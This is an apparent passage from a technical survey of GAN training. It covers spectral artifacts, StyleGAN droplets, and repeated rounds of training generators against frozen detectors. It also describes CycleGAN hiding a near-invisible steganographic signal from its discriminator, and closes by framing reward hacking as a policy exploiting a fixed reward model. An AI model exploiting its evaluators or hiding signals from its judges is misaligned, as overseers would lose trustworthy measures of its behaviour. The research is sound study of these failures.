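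SSD-GAN averages the usual discriminator's score $D$ with the score $C$ of a small classifier that receives the profile. Chen and colleagues block gradients through $C$, because the profile discards so much that its gradients made training worse. The classifier therefore only changes how much each image counts. When $D$ and $C$ are weighted equally, the generator's gradient for an image is proportional to $1/(D+C)$. If two images both have $D = 0.5$, one with $C = 0.1$ counts 2.3 times as much as one with $C = 0.9$. The classifier thus gives more weight to images with poor spectra but doesn't indicate which frequencies to change. Chen and colleagues reported a smaller spectral discrepancy and a better FID for StyleGAN, although distortions remained at the highest frequencies. In Schwarz and colleagues' comparison on another GAN, SSD-GAN improved the spectrum only slightly.

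Jung and Keuper (2020), in *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation*, gave the profile to a complete second discriminator and did pass its gradients to the generator. They object to Durall and colleagues' loss because real profiles vary, and their face photographs fell into two groups with clearly different high frequencies. Pulling every image toward one average can't reproduce that variety. They tested each GAN with two detectors, one trained on images from the standard GAN and one retrained on the new images. These are the results for DCGAN:

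| Image width | Training | FID | Earlier detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | Standard | 15.3 | 89% | 89% |
| 64 pixels | Spectral loss | 29.9 | 51% | 79% |
| 64 pixels | Spectral discriminator | 15.6 | 50% | 59% |
| 256 pixels | Standard | 20.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 256 pixels | Spectral loss | 29.8 | 50% | 100% |
| 256 pixels | Spectral discriminator | 20.9 | 50% | 89% |

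Both remedies look perfect against the earlier detector, whose 50% accuracy is no better than chance. Retraining the detector showed that, at 256 pixels, the spectral loss had only changed the trace, while the spectral discriminator had weakened it. Retrained detectors were 55% to 93% accurate across all the GANs that Jung and Keuper trained from scratch with the spectral discriminator.

Larger generators improved less, or lost more image quality. Schwarz and colleagues fine-tuned StyleGAN2 with the same kind of second discriminator. On faces, the accuracy of a spectral detector fell only from 99% to 94%, and FID rose from 2.8 to 3.1. On dogs, accuracy fell from 92% to 66%, but FID rose from 7.4 to 12.1. In their test without a generator, the second discriminator corrected the profile but made the pictures worse, because very different images can share a profile. Using the full spectrum improved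 the pictures, but the network they used would be hard to scale to large images.

### Droplets in StyleGAN

Some artifacts that discriminators missed during training were large enough to see. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019), which introduced StyleGAN2, describes blobs resembling water droplets in most StyleGAN images. Even when the droplet was not visible in the final image, it was present in the generator's feature maps from a resolution of 64 by 64 upward.

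*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* traces droplet artifacts to a normalization step that rescales every feature map to a fixed mean and variance, separately for each image. This destroys information about how strong one map is compared with another. A droplet gets around the problem because a single spike can set the scale of the whole map. Suppose a 64-by-64 map contains values of about 1 and −1, so its standard deviation is 1. Replacing a single value with 640 raises the standard deviation to about 10, because $640^2/4{,}096 = 100$. Dividing by that standard deviation shrinks the rest of the map to about a tenth of its former strength.

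The droplets disappeared when Karras and colleagues removed the normalization. Their final design instead rescales the filter weights based on the expected strength of the output, so a spike in one image no longer affects the scale. The repair barely changed FID on faces, which went from 4.40 to 4.39.

They found the droplets puzzling, since the discriminator should have been able to detect them. It may have detected them without being able to eliminate them. The droplet was missing from perhaps one image in a thousand, and those images were severely corrupted. If removing the droplet ruins the picture, a generator with this architecture scores better by keeping it, even against a discriminator that penalizes it.

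### Texture that sticks to the pixels

StyleGAN2 had a different fault, which appears only in motion. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), which introduced StyleGAN3, shows that when a small change in the noise vector makes a generated head turn, fine texture such as hair tends to stay at fixed pixel positions instead of moving with the head.

The layers that draw texture are supposed to position it using the coarser layers before them. But they can also get absolute positions from the image borders, from noise that the network adds at each pixel, and from aliasing, the false coarse patterns that appear when detail is too fine for the grid. According to *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, training amplifies even slight aliasing and combines it across scales until it can anchor texture to the pixel grid.

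A discriminator that scores still images can't directly penalize texture that fails to move with a face, because each frame can look realistic on its own. StyleGAN3 solved this by redesigning the generator's layers to suppress aliasing. Its FID matched StyleGAN2's, so this metric, which is also computed on still images, doesn't capture the improvement.

StyleGAN3 had visible artifacts of its own. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) reports banding in the skin in nearly all of StyleGAN3's selected samples, and nearly hexagonal patterns in a pair of glasses. It did not find the same banding in StyleGAN2's samples.

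### A hidden copy of the source image

In CycleGAN, training actively rewards a signal that the discriminator misses. CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of images without matched pairs. One generator, $F$, turns an aerial photograph $x$ into a street map, and another, $G$, turns a map $y$ into a photograph. Discriminators check that the results look like real maps and real photographs. A further loss requires each image to survive the round trip:

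$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|.$$

The map is meant to preserve the photograph's content, such as the layout of its streets. But a street map doesn't show every tree or the texture of a roof, and $G$ needs those details to reproduce the photograph exactly. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) found that $F$ learns to hide information about the photograph in the map as a nearly invisible high-frequency signal, which $G$ decodes.

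A faint signal in an image can store a compressed photograph of the same dimensions. A color image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and changing each by at most one brightness level can store one bit per number, or about 25 kilobytes in total. The round-trip loss falls as the hidden signal becomes more useful, and the discriminator penalizes the signal little as long as it stays faint. Upsampling artifacts, by contrast, are by-products that no part of the loss rewards.

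The hidden signal also makes CycleGAN fragile. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* compares CycleGAN's training to training a generator of adversarial examples, since $F$ learns to make small changes to a map that control what $G$ produces. It finds that the round-trip loss makes the model especially vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

Filtering out the high frequencies that carry the hidden signal is one way to prevent this without improving the discriminator. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) uses CycleGAN on microscope images of cell nuclei and sets the high-frequency DCT coefficients of the generated images to zero. The filter also erases real fine detail, including small bright spots inside the nuclei. The paper argues that this loss is acceptable because outlining the nuclei, its task, doesn't require such detail.

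## Do generators run out of artifacts when each one is penalized?

When researchers penalized a GAN's spectral artifacts, detectors retrained on the new images could usually still find artifacts. If training kept penalizing whatever the latest detector had learned to find, the generator might eventually have no artifacts left.

In *What makes fake images detectable?* (2020), Chai, Bau and colleagues tested one round of penalizing artifacts by fine-tuning a face GAN to fool a frozen classifier as well as its own discriminator. The classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to below 65%. Its ranking of real and fake images worsened less, so part of the drop came from its fixed threshold. Accuracy recovered when they trained a new classifier on the altered faces. The new classifier relied less on backgrounds than the first and more on facial features, which suggests that the generator could hide faults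 in plain backgrounds more easily than in textures such as hair.

### Five rounds of generators and classifiers

Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, extended the test to five rounds. They first trained a pool of StyleGAN2 models normally, on the same face photographs but from different random starting weights. They then trained ResNet-50 classifiers to distinguish the photographs from images made by 15 of these generators. They used many generators because a classifier trained on images from only one did not reliably detect images from the others.

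In the second round, they trained new generators from scratch with an extra term in the loss. For one generated image in round $r$, the loss is

$$L_G = -\log D(G(z)) - \varphi\sum_{j=1}^{r-1}\log C_j(G(z)),$$

where $D$ is the generator's own discriminator and $C_j$ is the probability of "real" from a frozen classifier of round $j$. Each new generator therefore had to fool one classifier from every earlier round. Pathak and Dufour then trained new classifiers on the new generators' images, and repeated the process.

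The table gives the percentage of generated images that each round's classifiers recognized as fake. The generators in these tests were not among those used to train the classifiers.

| | Round 1 generators | Round 2 generators | Round 3 generators | Round 4 generators | Round 5 generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 classifiers | 99.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Round 2 classifiers | 0.0 | 99.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
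| Round 3 classifiers | 0.1 | 73.4 | 95.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Round 4 classifiers | 0.4 | 86.8 | 18.4 | 93.1 | 1.8 |
| Round 5 classifiers | 0.7 | 71.3 | 51.0 | 6.8 | 85.8 |
| Mean FID | 37.0 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 36.4 | 36.8 |

Every round of generators evaded detection by the earlier classifiers, but new classifiers could still identify most of their images as fake. The classifiers were at least 95% accurate on real photographs, so they weren't just labeling every image fake. Penalizing the known artifacts had replaced them with different ones, without any measured loss of quality.

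Pathak and Dufour measured quality coarsely, though, relying on FID and their own inspection of the images. Their FIDs are far above the 2.8 that StyleGAN2 scored on faces in Schwarz and colleagues' experiment, and FID can miss visible distortions in faces. They could have missed a small improvement or decline in realism.

A small penalty was enough to change the generators. Pathak and Dufour set $\varphi$ to 0.001, so the slope of each extra term with respect to the classifier's logit was at most 0.001, compared with up to 1 for the discriminator's term. The generators still learned to fool the classifiers early in training. This suggests that the discriminator scored different sets of artifacts almost equally.

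### What the classifiers never learned

Classifiers from later rounds missed almost all images from the original generators. These classifiers were trained from scratch without those images, so the misses were not caused by later training overwriting earlier learning. A judge can therefore miss old faults simply because it was trained only on current outputs.

An accurate classifier can also miss faults in the images it was trained on. Round 3 classifiers recognized 73.4% of round 2 images, so the two rounds must have had some trace in common. But round 2 classifiers recognized only 1.3% of round 3 images. They had probably learned an easier trace that was enough to separate round 2 images from photographs, so their training didn't require them to learn the shared one.

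The generators within a round mostly moved to the same new artifacts, although they had trained independently. If they had moved to different ones, classifiers trained on 15 of the generators could not have recognized images from the rest. Pathak and Dufour report a similar result in their supplement. They fine-tuned a finished round 1 generator to fool a round 1 classifier. It soon fooled another round 1 classifier too, and a round 2 classifier began to recognize its images.

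Not all faults are shared in this way. In *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026), four small diffusion models differed only in their random seeds, but the conditions that made one model's outputs collapse did not affect the others as strongly.

### Generators that face only the latest classifier

Pathak and Dufour suggest that StyleGAN2 produces some artifacts more readily than others. Suppose it most readily produces artifact S, then T if a classifier penalizes S, and U if classifiers penalize both. Round 2 generators then switch to T, and round 2 classifiers learn to detect only T. Round 3 generators can return to S if they are trained against only those classifiers, but they have to move on to U if they are also trained against a round 1 classifier.

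Pathak and Dufour tested this by requiring each generator to fool only a classifier from the previous round. The generators alternated between two sets of artifacts. They fooled the previous round's classifiers, but classifiers from two rounds earlier easily recognized their images.

Another possible reason the generators agreed is that every ResNet-50 classifier in a round may share some blind spot, and all the generators may have learned the same pattern to exploit it, much like an adversarial example. The next classifiers would then have learned that pattern as the new artifact. This explanation also fits the alternation, since a generator gains nothing by exploiting a classifier that is no longer in its loss.

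### Were the artifacts starting to run out?

By round five, the classifiers' accuracy on generators from their own round had fallen from 99.3% to 85.8%, and the standard deviation had risen from 0.2 to 11.2 percentage points. Pathak and Dufour think the generators may have begun to develop different artifacts from one another. A classifier trained on 15 generators would then miss some of the others, even if every generator still had obvious artifacts. Alternatively, the artifacts may have been getting fainter, and only this would mean that the generators were running out of them. Training and testing a classifier on images from a single round-five generator would help distinguish the two explanations.

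Freezing the classifiers within each round also limits what the experiment can show. Because the classifiers never adapted, a generator could settle on a new artifact early and keep it. If they had kept training, they could have started to penalize the new artifact as soon as it appeared. That might have removed more artifacts or led the generator through a longer cycle of them. Continued training isn't enough by itself to eliminate artifacts, since each generator's discriminator kept training and artifacts still remained in every round.

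### Different classifiers rely on different artifacts

Generators trained to fool one kind of classifier often did not fool another. Pathak and Dufour trained round 2 generators against a ResNet-50, an Inception-v3 or a MobileNetV2 classifier, then tested them on separate classifiers of all three kinds. The table gives the average percentage of generated images that the test classifiers recognized as fake.

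| Classifier used in the test | Generator trained to fool ResNet-50 | Generator trained to fool Inception-v3 | Generator trained to fool MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5 | 74 | 50 |
| Inception-v3 | 51 | 16 | 53 |
| MobileNetV2 | 31 | 36 | 41 |

Some of the original artifacts therefore probably remained in images that ResNet-50 no longer recognized, so one judge's failure to detect an artifact does not show that the artifact is gone.

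MobileNetV2 classifiers differed even from each other. In a set of ten, six appeared to have learned nearly the same artifacts, and two others a different set. When a generator was trained to fool either of those two, the six still recognized at least 98% of its images. The two recognized between 17% and 59% of images from generators trained to fool one of the six. Pathak and Dufour suggest that MobileNetV2, with about a tenth as many parameters as the other two networks, can learn only some of the available artifacts. But the three networks also differ in design, so the experiment doesn't show that size is the cause.

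Newer detectors also rely on different evidence. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) found that networks with different architectures focused on different parts of an image even when they gave the same answer. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found that a detector built on a large pretrained vision model relied mainly on low-frequency cues. This reliance may help explain a weakness described in *Déjà VAE* (2026). Simple classifiers that use such models' final features match specialized detectors on standard benchmarks but are "essentially blind" to real photographs that have merely passed through a diffusion model's autoencoder.

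Using several judges helps only if they miss different artifacts. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that widely used reward models for aesthetics, human preference and agreement with the prompt all failed to penalize structural artifacts.

### A small generator with fewer alternatives

Pathak and Dufour also tried the method on handwritten digits with DCGAN, a much smaller network than StyleGAN2. When they gave the classifier enough weight in the loss, the generator learned to fool it. But five other classifiers of the same design still classified the digits as fake, so the generator had probably exploited a quirk of one classifier without removing the artifact they all used to detect fakes. At higher weights, the digits deteriorated.

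A small generator may be unable to draw good digits without that artifact, just as the original StyleGAN may have needed its droplets. But this experiment also used simpler images and a different classifier, so the generator's size may not explain the result.

### Similar experiments with diffusion models

Experiments on diffusion models from 2025 and 2026 have usually trained one generator rather than a pool, which makes it harder to tell whether generators share artifacts. *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to raise the scores that frozen detectors gave to images from FLUX.1-dev. A detector that was not part of the reward also rated the new images as more real, and its average score rose from 14.9 to 31.7 out of 100. When GPT-5 had to choose the more realistic of two pictures, it preferred the model's image to a real photograph 43% of the time, up from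 13%. Agreement between such different judges suggests that some visible faults, such as oily-looking skin, decreased. But *RealGen* did not retrain a detector on the new images, so other artifacts may have replaced those faults.

In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce images that a ResNet-50 detector would classify as real, with a penalty for differing too much from the images the original model would have made. They then retrained the detector on the new images together with its earlier data, and repeated both steps. The detector's average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 63.5% to 78.1% after the first round, 79.4% after the second and 80.1% after the third. They conclude that later rounds "tend to revisit similar variations".

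This could mean that the generator was running out of new artifacts, but the benchmarks aren't enough to confirm it. They contain images from many other generators, so progress on them would also level off if Stable Diffusion kept finding new artifacts that the others didn't share. For example, BigGAN images have a grid-like spectrum that the fine-tuned model's images lacked, and the retrained ResNet-50 improved little on them. The judge's architecture also mattered, since a detector built on DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, reached 95% on one set of BigGAN images after similar training.

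*SPARED* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model that edits real photographs as the generator and a language model that can read images as the detector. The detector trained for three rounds, and between rounds the editor trained against a frozen copy of it. On one benchmark, the detector's accuracy rose from 72.1% after the first round to 76.0% after the second and 79.5% after the third. It reached only 74.3% when the detector instead trained further on the first round's images, and 73.7% when it trained on new images from an editor that hadn't been trained against it. The trained editor therefore seems to have exposed faults that ordinary edited images did not.

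After the third round, the detector's average accuracy across ten families of image generators that it had never trained on rose from 90.2% to 92.8%, but its accuracy on images from the Janus family fell from 86.5% to 73.1%. Bao and colleagues attribute the drop to the editor's reward, which doesn't account for how difficult each family is for the detector. As in Pathak and Dufour's table, a judge trained on harder, newer fakes became less reliable on some others. Adding ordinary detection data to the detector's training raised its accuracy on Janus to 84.3%.

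## What keeps a retrained discriminator useful?

A retrained discriminator can learn to penalize new faults, but this helps the generator only if better outputs still score higher. That may stop being true even while the discriminator keeps learning. The discriminator may separate real from generated images so completely that small improvements no longer change its score. It may also memorize the real images, or learn too slowly to correct a generator that is exploiting it.

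### The trouble with a perfect discriminator

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed why a discriminator can usually separate real images from generated ones perfectly. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a 64-by-64 color image outputs 12,288 numbers, but its possible images all lie on a thin surface of at most 100 dimensions. Photographs probably lie on a thin surface too. Two such surfaces almost never coincide, just as two wires thrown into a room hardly ever lie along each other. Some discriminator can then give almost every real image a 1 and almost every generated one a 0, with a slope of zero at nearly all of them. This holds however close the surfaces are, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum of $\log 2$ even when the generated images look excellent.

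In "Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks" (2017), Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, then froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. With the minimax loss, the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps.

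The non-saturating loss can instead produce unstable gradients. Its gradient with respect to a generated image has size $\|\nabla_x D\|/D$, and a nearly perfect discriminator makes both the numerator and the denominator tiny. If $D$ falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 while $\|\nabla_x D\|$ stays the same, the gradient grows tenfold. In the experiments, gradients generally grew and became noisier as the discriminator improved, and the resulting updates made the images worse.

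Arjovsky and Bottou suggest adding noise to both real and generated images before the discriminator scores them. The noise spreads out the thin surfaces on which the two sets of images lie until they overlap, so the density ratio changes gradually between them. The generator's updates must use the noisy images too. Otherwise the generator optimizes over a surface so thin that errors there don't affect the discriminator's loss, and it can learn to produce adversarial examples.

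### Limiting the slope

The Wasserstein GAN limits how steeply the score can change. Its discriminator, called a critic, gives each image an unbounded score $f(x)$ and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[f(G(z))],$$

with the slope of $f$ at most 1 everywhere. The maximum equals the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated distributions.

In the Dirac-GAN, where all the data sits at 0 and the generator outputs $\theta$, the best critic's score falls by 1 for each unit of distance from 0. The generator therefore gets a slope of 1 toward the data whether $\theta$ is 5 or 0.05. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) argues for training the critic to its optimum, because further training makes its gradient more reliable instead of removing it. It also claims that an optimal critic makes mode collapse impossible. Real training falls short of that optimum,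 and a small GAN with the Wasserstein loss missed most of the types in the stacked-digit tests described earlier.

The original Wasserstein GAN limits the critic's slope by clipping its weights to a small range. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced clipping with a penalty that pulls the slope toward 1. But a slope of 1 pushes the generator away from the data even after its samples match the data, which Huang and colleagues give as the reason the penalty doesn't make training converge. The $R_1$ penalty pulls the slope at real data toward zero, which lets the generator settle.

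### A discriminator that learns too slowly

The discriminator doesn't change between updates, so if it learns slowly, the generator has time to exploit it. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) gives each network its own learning rate, which lets the discriminator adapt faster without extra updates. The paper proves convergence to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can improve its own loss by a small change. The proof assumes that the discriminator would converge if the generator were held fixed.

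The simplest Dirac-GAN violates this assumption because the discriminator's slope keeps growing while the generator stays away from the data. Suppose the generator again starts at −1 and the discriminator's slope at 1. If the discriminator learns four times as fast as the generator, the generator's greatest distance from the data falls from 1.41 to 1.12, but it still circles forever. With $R_1$, the slope settles at $-\theta/\gamma$ for any fixed generator output $\theta$, so with a fast discriminator the generator moves steadily to the data at 0. Separate learning rates can therefore complement gradient penalties but not replace them.

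### Memorizing the real images

In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020), Karras, Aittala and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of a 70,000-photograph face dataset. Each run improved at first, but then its FID began to rise, sooner with fewer photographs. The discriminator's scores for real and generated images drifted apart, while real photographs it had not trained on began to score more like generated ones, a sign that it had memorized its training photographs. The discriminator's gradients came to depend on only a few features, so the generator could produce nonsense in the others. Making the discriminator smaller usually hurt the results and did not prevent overfitting.

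Training on randomly altered copies of each image keeps image classifiers from memorizing the originals. In a GAN, altering only the real images would teach the generator to produce altered images. Karras and colleagues therefore alter both the real and generated images that the discriminator receives, including during generator updates. The generator can then match the altered real images only by producing normal ones, as long as the alterations don't hide differences between real and generated images.

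Suppose a program rotates each image, real or generated, with probability $p$, choosing among 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees at random. With $p = 0.8$, 40% of upright photographs stay upright and 20% end up in each of the other positions. If a generator draws sideways faces, 40% of them will still be sideways after rotation, so the discriminator can detect the error. With $p = 1$, all four positions are equally common whichever way the original faces pointed, so the discriminator can't detect it. In practice, generated faces were always upright when $p$ was below about 0.85.

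An earlier method instead trained the discriminator to give an image and its altered copy the same score, deliberately making it insensitive to the alterations. When the alterations were small shifts, the generator produced randomly shifted faces.

The best $p$ depends on the dataset and changes during training, so Karras and colleagues adjust it automatically with adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA). ADA raises $p$ when more than 80% of the training images have positive logits and lowers it when fewer do. The table shows results for StyleGAN2 trained from scratch, with Kernel Inception Distance (KID) multiplied by 1,000. KID uses the same features as FID but is not biased by small samples. Lower is better for both metrics.

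| Dataset | Training images | FID without ADA | FID with ADA | KID without ADA | KID with ADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in museum art | 1,336 | 57.26 | 18.22 | 35.66 | 2.41 |
| Breast cancer tissue | 1,944 | 97.72 | 15.71 | 89.76 | 2.88 |
| Dogs | About 5,000 | 19.37 | 7.40 | 9.62 | 1.16 |

The gains were smaller for cats, where FID fell from 5.13 to 3.55, and for wild animals, where it fell from 3.48 to 3.05. Even CIFAR-10's 50,000 images were too few. ADA cut FID there from 6.96 to 3.49 for a GAN trained with class labels, and further tuning cut it to 2.42. But with only 2,000 faces, $p$ rose past the safe range and FID began to worsen. With 140,000 images (the full set plus mirror images), every kind of alteration made the results worse.

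### R3GAN

Huang and colleagues combined gradient penalties with a different loss in R3GAN. The usual loss compares each image with one fixed threshold, so the generator can succeed by moving all its outputs just past it. R3GAN uses a loss from *The relativistic discriminator* (2018), which compares each generated image with a real one. If $h$ is the discriminator's logit, the discriminator minimizes

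$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}},\, z \sim p_z}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-(h(x) - h(G(z)))}\right)\right],$$

and the generator tries to reverse the comparison. Huang and colleagues argue that this keeps a decision boundary near every real image, which makes it harder to drop part of the data.

The ideal discriminator for this loss still gives the log density ratio, up to a constant, as in the earlier language-model comparisons. Against a frozen discriminator, the generator would still do best by producing only the highest-scoring output. Any benefit must therefore come from how real networks train. Earlier work had proved that the paired loss has no bad local minima with missing modes, but gradient descent may still fail to reach the solution. Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent doesn't always converge without a penalty, but that with $R_1$, or the same penalty on generated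 images ($R_2$), it converges if it starts close enough to the solution.

Their test on 1,000 types of stacked digits separates the effects of the loss and the penalties:

| Loss | $R_1$ only | $R_1$ and $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Diverged | 693 types, KL divergence 0.93 |
| Paired | Diverged | 1,000 types, KL divergence 0.08 |

With both penalties in place, the paired loss restored the missing types. On faces, most of the improvement came from a modern network design. Removing StyleGAN2's special features raised FID from 7.52 to 12.46. The new loss then lowered it to 11.65, and the new design lowered it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues credit the stable loss with making the redesign possible, but these experiments don't include the new design with the old loss.

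With longer training, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On 64-pixel ImageNet pictures, it scored 2.09 with one pass, while the diffusion model EDM scored 2.23 with 79 passes. Its recall on these pictures, a measure of how much of the data's variety the generator covers, was 0.59, slightly below the score of about 0.63 for many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues did not test it on larger ImageNet pictures or on text-to-image generation.

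### Retraining only part of the judge

A discriminator can also start with features from a network trained on another task. In *Projected GANs Converge Faster* (2021), Sauer, Chitta and colleagues pass real and generated images through a frozen pretrained network, mix its features across channels and resolutions, and train discriminators on the mixed features. Their method matched the best earlier FIDs up to 40 times faster, cutting one training run from five days to less than three hours.

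Some of that improvement reflects features shared with the metric, because the frozen network and the Inception network behind FID were both trained to classify ImageNet images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found more distorted faces from Projected FastGAN than from StyleGAN2 at a similar FID. Participants in Sauer and colleagues' own study also favored StyleGAN2's faces for quality and variety. The two systems have different generators as well as different discriminators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the frozen features. But the distance in CLIP's features agreed with human judgments, which supports the explanation that the discriminator had trained the generator to reproduce details that ImageNet classifiers use.

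Kynkäänniemi and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes FID unreliable, not that it is a bad idea. KID and the usual measures of precision and recall have the same problem because they also use features from ImageNet classifiers. Huang and colleagues therefore list GANs that use pretraining separately. One of them, StyleGAN-XL, has a better FID than R3GAN on CIFAR-10 (1.85 against 1.96) but lower recall (0.47 against 0.57).

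Frozen features also limit what retraining can correct, because new final layers can't detect a fault that doesn't change those features. Newer systems often take their features from a diffusion model instead of a classifier. *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026) freezes the encoder of its diffusion teacher and trains only small layers on top, limiting their weights for stability.

### Adversarial training after diffusion

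*Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (Lin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) retrains the whole discriminator. Its method, adversarial post-training (APT), turns a diffusion model into a generator that makes an image or a two-second video in one pass. Both networks start from the diffusion model and have about 8 billion parameters. The discriminator compares the generator's outputs with real data rather than a teacher model's outputs, so the teacher's quality does not limit the generator's.

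Direct adversarial training collapsed, so Lin and colleagues first trained the generator to imitate the diffusion model in one step, which gave blurry images but a workable starting point. The discriminator combines features from several layers. It also receives randomly chosen diffusion timesteps, because always using the timestep for a clean image caused collapse.

The software for training such large networks couldn't compute $R_1$, which requires the gradient of a gradient. Lin and colleagues instead penalize the change in score when they add slight noise to a real image:

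$$\left(D(x) - D(x + \epsilon)\right)^2, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma I).$$

For small noise, the score changes by about $\epsilon \cdot \nabla_x D$, so the average penalty is about $\sigma\|\nabla_x D\|^2$, which is $R_1$ up to a constant. Without this penalty, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero and the generator produced plain colored panels, the failure that Arjovsky and Bottou predicted.

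People compared the results with the original model's 25-step outputs. The score is the percentage who preferred APT minus the percentage who preferred the original:

| Output | Visual fidelity | Structural integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Image, one step | +37.2 | −13.1 |
| Video, one step | +10.4 | −38.5 |
| Video, two steps | +32.3 | −31.3 |

APT gave more realistic colors and detail but more malformed objects and bodies, and its outputs matched their prompts less well. Lin and colleagues suspect that a one-step generator lacks the capacity to switch sharply between different kinds of image, so some noise vectors produce a malformed mixture. A better discriminator might not fix that. Training was also stable only for a while, so they kept the image model from update 350, before quality began to decline.

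Later work extends the approach. *SeedVR2* (2025) applies APT to video restoration and changes the loss to make training more stable. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) uses a relativistic discriminator to recover audio detail that earlier training had smoothed away. *ROAD* (2026) trains large one-step text-to-image generators with an adversarial loss alone.

*Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) adds a penalty on the distance between the generator's input noise and its output. Suppose the noise and the data are each equally likely to be −1 or 1. A generator that keeps the sign and one that reverses it produce the same distribution, so the discriminator can't favor either. The penalty favors keeping the sign, which gives the generator one fixed target. But *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) reports that training becomes less stable as the method divides generation into smaller time steps. *Latent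 Diffusion-GAN* (2026) also reports instability in Diffusion-GAN, an older method that combines GANs with diffusion. It improved at first, then began to diverge after about 1.3 million steps.

### Is there a point where training can stop?

At a Nash equilibrium, engineers could freeze the discriminator and the generator still couldn't improve its score by changing. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists when the generator can match the data exactly. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) proved in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that there may be none when it can't.

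In one of their examples, the data follows a bell curve that is wider than any the generator can produce. Suppose the data has a standard deviation of 2 and the generator's is at most 1. If the generator centers its outputs on 0, the ideal discriminator scores an output of 0 at 1/3 and an output of 3 at 0.94, because values near 3 are more common in the data than in the generator's outputs. The generator can then raise its score by shifting all its outputs to one side, and the discriminator has to change in response. But if the data is narrower than anything the generator can produce, the Wasserstein versions of the game do have an equilibrium.

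Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces for 200,000 generator steps, then froze each discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. In all six cases, the generator's loss fell rapidly while its images lost their quality completely. The GAD experiment compared frozen and co-trained discriminators with different training histories. This experiment used the same discriminator before and after freezing, so it is much cleaner evidence that continued updates were preventing the collapse.

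They propose a weaker condition, the proximal equilibrium, which lets the discriminator respond before the generator's loss counts:

$$V_\lambda(G, D) = \max_{\tilde D}\; V(G, \tilde D) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\tilde D - D\|^2.$$

Here $V$ is the original objective, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away from the current discriminator $D$. A very large $\lambda$ gives the ordinary Nash condition, while $\lambda = 0$ lets the discriminator respond without restriction. They proved that Wasserstein GANs have such equilibria under certain conditions. When they repeated the freezing experiment but let the saved discriminator take 50 temporary steps before each generator update, image quality hardly changed. The discriminator returned to its saved weights each time, so adapting briefly to the current generator was enough to maintain quality, without learning accumulated across updates.

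Training with this objective raised the Inception Score of one GAN on CIFAR-10 from 5.12 to 5.72. It also used 20 discriminator steps per generator step instead of 5, so some of the gain may come from the extra discriminator training.

Arora and colleagues proved that a mixture of several generators can reach an approximate equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by changing. But an equilibrium guarantees only that discriminators of the chosen kind can't find a larger difference, and their earlier result shows that a limited set of images can fool every discriminator of a given size. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) describes how a larger family of discriminators can detect more differences, while a smaller one is more likely to find differences that hold beyond the training images. According to *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees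 of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), for some families of networks, a discriminator's failure to find a difference does imply that the real and generated distributions are close, provided that some generator in the family can match the data exactly.

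## Does retraining a reward model prevent reward hacking?

In reinforcement learning, the policy, the network that chooses actions or writes answers, corresponds to a GAN's generator, and the reward model is the judge whose score the policy learns to raise. If the reward model never changes, the policy can learn to exploit its scoring errors, which is reward hacking. Retraining can correct those errors only if it adds new information about which outputs are good. That information usually comes from reference examples, as in a GAN, or from people who compare the policy's latest outputs.

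### Imitating an expert

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the GAN almost unchanged to imitation learning, with an expert's recorded behavior as the real data. The discriminator receives a situation $s$ and an action $a$, and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that the pair came from the policy rather than the expert. The policy learns to lower its average $\log D(s,a)$, which moves its pairs toward ones that look like the expert's. With an ideal discriminator, this reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's pairs and the policy's, as a GAN does for images.

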